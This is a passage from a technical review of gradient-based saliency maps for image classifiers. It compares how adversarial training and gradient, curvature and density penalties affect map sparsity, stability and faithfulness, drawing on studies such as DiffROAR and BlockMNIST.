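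The table gives three measures for plain gradient maps. The Gini index measures sparsity and is 0 if all pixels have equal values and close to 1 if a few pixels hold nearly all of the total value. Relative output stability compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores, and lower is better. The removal score is higher if accuracy falls faster when the highest-ranked pixels are removed.

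| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 / 11.03 / 0.22 | 0.74 / 13.12 / 0.21 | 0.73 / 11.77 / 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 / 2.33 / 0.20 | 0.68 / 2.55 / 0.23 | 0.67 / 2.54 / 0.24 |
| Imagenette | 0.51 / 2.74 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 2.88 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 2.77 / 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but worsened relative output stability on all three datasets. Smoothing recovered part of the loss, though almost none on CIFAR-10, and stability stayed worse than in the ordinary network. The measure may explain some of this, because the scores of an adversarially trained network barely react to small changes, and dividing by the change in scores can give a large number even if the map is steady. When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise and compared the maps directly, adversarial training made them more stable,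 and smoothing improved them further.

The Imagenette networks are weak evidence. Adversarial training lowered their clean accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8%, yet they classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly at a budget of 1/255. The attack used in training took steps of 2/255, twice the budget, which may be why the training added so little robustness.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps from the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students rated the maps' sufficiency as explanations 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 with smoothing. Their trust ratings were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, so smoothing added little there. Unlike the 2018 study, which asked people about the networks' mistakes, this one asked about the maps themselves. It still measured only whether people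 found the maps convincing, not whether the maps were correct.

### How the attack determines the shape of the map

The dual-norm argument also explains why adversarial training makes maps sparser. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, generalize it by letting the attacker pay a cost h(δ) for each perturbation δ. To first order, the attacker's best gain is

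max over δ of [δ · ∇L − h(δ)],

which depends only on the gradient ∇L. This maximum is known as the Fenchel conjugate of h. Training against such an attacker adds it to the loss, so the choice of cost determines the penalty on the gradient:

- A limit of ε on the change to each pixel gives a penalty of ε times the ℓ1 norm, as in ordinary per-pixel adversarial training.
- A limit of ε on the Euclidean length of the change within each patch gives ε times the sum of the gradient's lengths in the patches, called the group norm.
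- A cost of zero up to ε₁ per pixel and (|δ| − ε₁)²/(4ε₂) beyond that gives ε₁ times the ℓ1 norm plus ε₂ times the squared ℓ2 norm, called the elastic net. For a pixel with gradient g > 0, the attacker's best change is ε₁ + 2ε₂g, which gains ε₁g + ε₂g².

These norms favour different maps. The gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same ℓ2 norm, but their ℓ1 norms are 7 and 5, so an ℓ1 penalty favours the one concentrated on a single pixel. The group norm favours gradients concentrated in fewer patches. If the first two of four pixels form one patch and the last two form another, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) have the same ℓ1 norm, but their group norms are 1.41 and 2.

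Gong and colleagues trained EfficientNet classifiers on Imagenette this way, mostly with one-step attacks. The ordinary network had a Gini index of 46.5% and an accuracy of 89.0%. With the ℓ1 version, the index rose to 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.5% at ε = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, while accuracy was 90.5%, 84.1% and 78.9%. The group norm gave indices of only 49% to 53%, which makes sense because it spreads the gradient within each patch. Maps from the new networks also held up better under attacks designed to change them, and were more consistent between two networks trained from different random starting points on partly different data.

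Adding the norms directly to the loss, without an attacker, failed to produce structured maps, though the evidence is a few example pictures. Gong and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of optimizing such a loss. ReLUs are probably not the reason, because EfficientNet normally uses a smooth activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did make a direct ℓ1 penalty work, with an adaptive optimizer and a cautious start to training.

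A cost that varies from pixel to pixel gives a weighted penalty, similar to a soft version of the mask in the "right for the right reasons" method. Gong and colleagues used such a penalty on photographs of birds, with weights taken from recordings of where experts looked. The overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the map and in the gaze recording rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. Training optimized this agreement directly, so it is poor evidence that the network uses the same features as the experts, for the reason Dembinsky and colleagues gave.

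### Whether large gradients mark the features that matter

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested faithfulness by retraining. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of a trained network's input gradient. They made one copy of the dataset with only the top k% of pixels and another with only the bottom k%, and trained a new network on each. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the accuracy of the network trained on the top-ranked pixels minus that of the network trained on the bottom-ranked ones. A random ranking scores zero on average.

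For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. Simple fully connected networks did better on SVHN, but on Fashion-MNIST their gradients were mostly no better than a random ranking. Adversarially trained networks scored above zero fairly consistently on all four datasets, and larger perturbation budgets in training raised the score.

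DiffROAR tests whether the highlighted pixels carry information about the class, but it doesn't directly test whether the original network used them. To check this, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset where the relevant part of each image is known. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, with the digit randomly at the top or bottom. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction, so they relied on the digit. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both the digit and the pattern, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

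When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, ordinary gradients no longer highlighted the uninformative pattern below it. They concluded that the gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images, and called this feature leakage. They also proved that, on a simplified dataset, a very wide network with one hidden layer and the widest possible margin can have equally large gradients at every position where the signal ever appears.

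A small version of their dataset shows how leakage arises and why adversarial training removes it. Each input has ten numbers, all zero except for one of the first five, which is 1 or −1 and gives the label. Adding up the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, but the gradient is then 1 at all five positions, although only one holds the signal. An attacker who can change each number by 0.35 can shift this sum by 1.75 and reverse the answer. A classifier that ignores values between −0.4 and 0.4, and adds up only the amounts by which the others exceed this range, still classifies correctly under this attack, because the signal exceeds the range by at least 0.25 and the other positions contribute nothing. Its gradient is nonzero only at the signal.

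The gradient therefore correctly shows that the first classifier would respond if something appeared in the empty positions, which an attacker can exploit. But this leakage makes the gradient a misleading guide to which pixels produced the answer.

### Gradient and density penalties on BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues did not test networks trained with gradient penalties. In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Peiyu Yang and colleagues did, and compared them with their own density penalty. The density penalty shrinks

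‖Σᵢ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ‖,

where zᵢ is the score of class i and pᵢ its probability.

Leakage is the length of the integrated-gradients map on the meaningless pattern, and would ideally be zero. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from a black image to the actual one and multiplies the result by the pixel values. The table gives leakage for fully connected networks, along with their accuracy on clean images and under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.3.

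| Training | Leakage | Clean | Euclidean attack | Per-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 99.12% | 73.57% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 3.461 | 94.56% | 83.46% | 21.14% |
| Second-derivative penalty | 4.258 | 98.48% | 80.06% | 0.00% |
| Density penalty | 2.259 | 93.05% | 85.41% | 29.36% |
| PGD training | 2.313 | 98.97% | 92.75% | 28.05% |

The gradient penalty improved robustness but reduced leakage by only 5%, compared with 38% for the density penalty. In a convolutional network (VGG11), the gradient penalty increased leakage from 3.418 to 3.792. Penalizing second derivatives, which limits curvature, also increased leakage. PGD training reduced leakage about as much as the density penalty and lost almost no clean accuracy. The per-pixel figures may be too high, because 20 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by only 0.2 from where the attack starts.

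Yang and colleagues also used insertion scores. This test starts from a black image, restores pixels in the map's order of importance, and records the network's output as it does so. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when the map ranks the decisive pixels first. Networks with the density penalty scored higher than ordinary and gradient-penalized ones on BlockMNIST digits, photographs of celebrities and pictures of birds. But Yang and colleagues published scores only for individual images that they considered representative, not averages. Mostly black images are also unlike anything in the training data, so the score depends partly on how a network responds to such unfamiliar inputs.

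Better maps would be more valuable if the networks also relied less on confounds. In the celebrity photographs, most people with blond hair are women, and ordinary networks classified only 49.9% of the worst group correctly. The gradient penalty raised this to 82.7% and the density penalty to 85.6%. On birds with misleading backgrounds, however, the gradient penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 58.2%, and the density penalty left it almost unchanged at 63.8%. Yang and colleagues trained the penalized networks with a different learning rate, so the penalty may not be the only cause of these differences.

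### Maps that change while the classifier does not

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection to maps made from class scores. Adding the same function g(x) to every score changes the map but not the predictions, just as adding 100x₂ to both scores in the two-class example left every probability the same. If ∇g is large and looks like a cat, the map will look like a cat for every image.

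The loss gradient does not have this weakness, because the added part, g, cancels out, but it can still change a great deal while the loss hardly changes. Adding a ripple of 0.001 · sin(10,000x) to the loss shifts its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. A curvature penalty would discourage such a ripple, which has a curvature of up to 100,000. But penalizing the loss's gradient or curvature does not constrain g, so anyone who regularizes the loss should also compute the map from the loss or a log-probability, as Mehrpanah and colleagues do.

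This objection applies especially to the density penalty. Subtracting the logarithm of Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) from every score reduces the penalty to zero without changing any probability, so a network can do this and remain just as easy to attack. Yang and colleagues' networks did become more robust, so the penalty must have changed more than the map. But they computed leakage from the class scores, so some of the 38% reduction may come from the part of the gradient that doesn't affect predictions. The density penalty also did best in their pixel-removal test on CIFAR images, but they measured changes in the scores, while Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring changes in probability or accuracy.

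One test of faithfulness used an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. It replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's average value and measured how well accuracy held up. Networks trained with a gradient-norm penalty kept more of their accuracy than ordinary ones, though their clean accuracy was slightly lower (76.6% against 78.0%). They may have done so because they were more robust to the altered pixels, so a second test used only the ordinary network and chose which pixels to replace using the other networks' gradients. The penalized network's gradients identified the unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients.

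Srinivas and Fleuret take this to mean that the penalized gradients explain more. But a different network's gradient contains no information about the ordinary network, so it probably scores well because it marks the object, which any classifier needs. In that case the test, like DiffROAR, gives high scores to maps that pick out informative pixels, and does not show that a map is faithful to a particular network.

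Srinivas and Fleuret explain the result by treating a class score as a measure of how probable an image is within that class, so its gradient describes what the class looks like. When they changed random images to raise a class score, a separate classifier recognized the intended class in 80.1% of the images made with the gradient-penalized network, against 59.5% for the ordinary one. This fits the off-manifold account of why regularized gradients look sensible. It also means that a map can become more informative about the data without becoming more informative about the classifier. They advise against using score gradients as explanations, but for people who must use them, they recommend networks trained with a gradient-norm penalty or with a method that fits the scores to the data distribution.

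### Which penalty improves what

| Training | Stability | Sparsity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm penalty | Clear gain for a ResNet on Imagenette | No measured gain | Better at finding informative pixels, but little effect on leakage |
| Curvature penalty | Expected from theory, with little direct measurement | Not measured | More leakage on BlockMNIST |
| Adversarial training | Gains under noise and attack, but a loss relative to the change in scores | Clear gain, especially with per-pixel attacks | Higher DiffROAR and less leakage |
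| Density penalty | Gradients about as steady under noise as with CURE | Not measured | Less leakage, though the measure uses class scores |

Sparser explanations can also be less faithful. In the Imagenette experiments of Gong and colleagues, the average DiffROAR score was 1.81 for the ordinary network and 2.95 for the ℓ1 version at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.10, the map was much sparser but the score fell to 1.97. The strongest group-norm setting scored 0.40, well below the ordinary network. The best score, 3.24, came from an elastic net of moderate strength, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.
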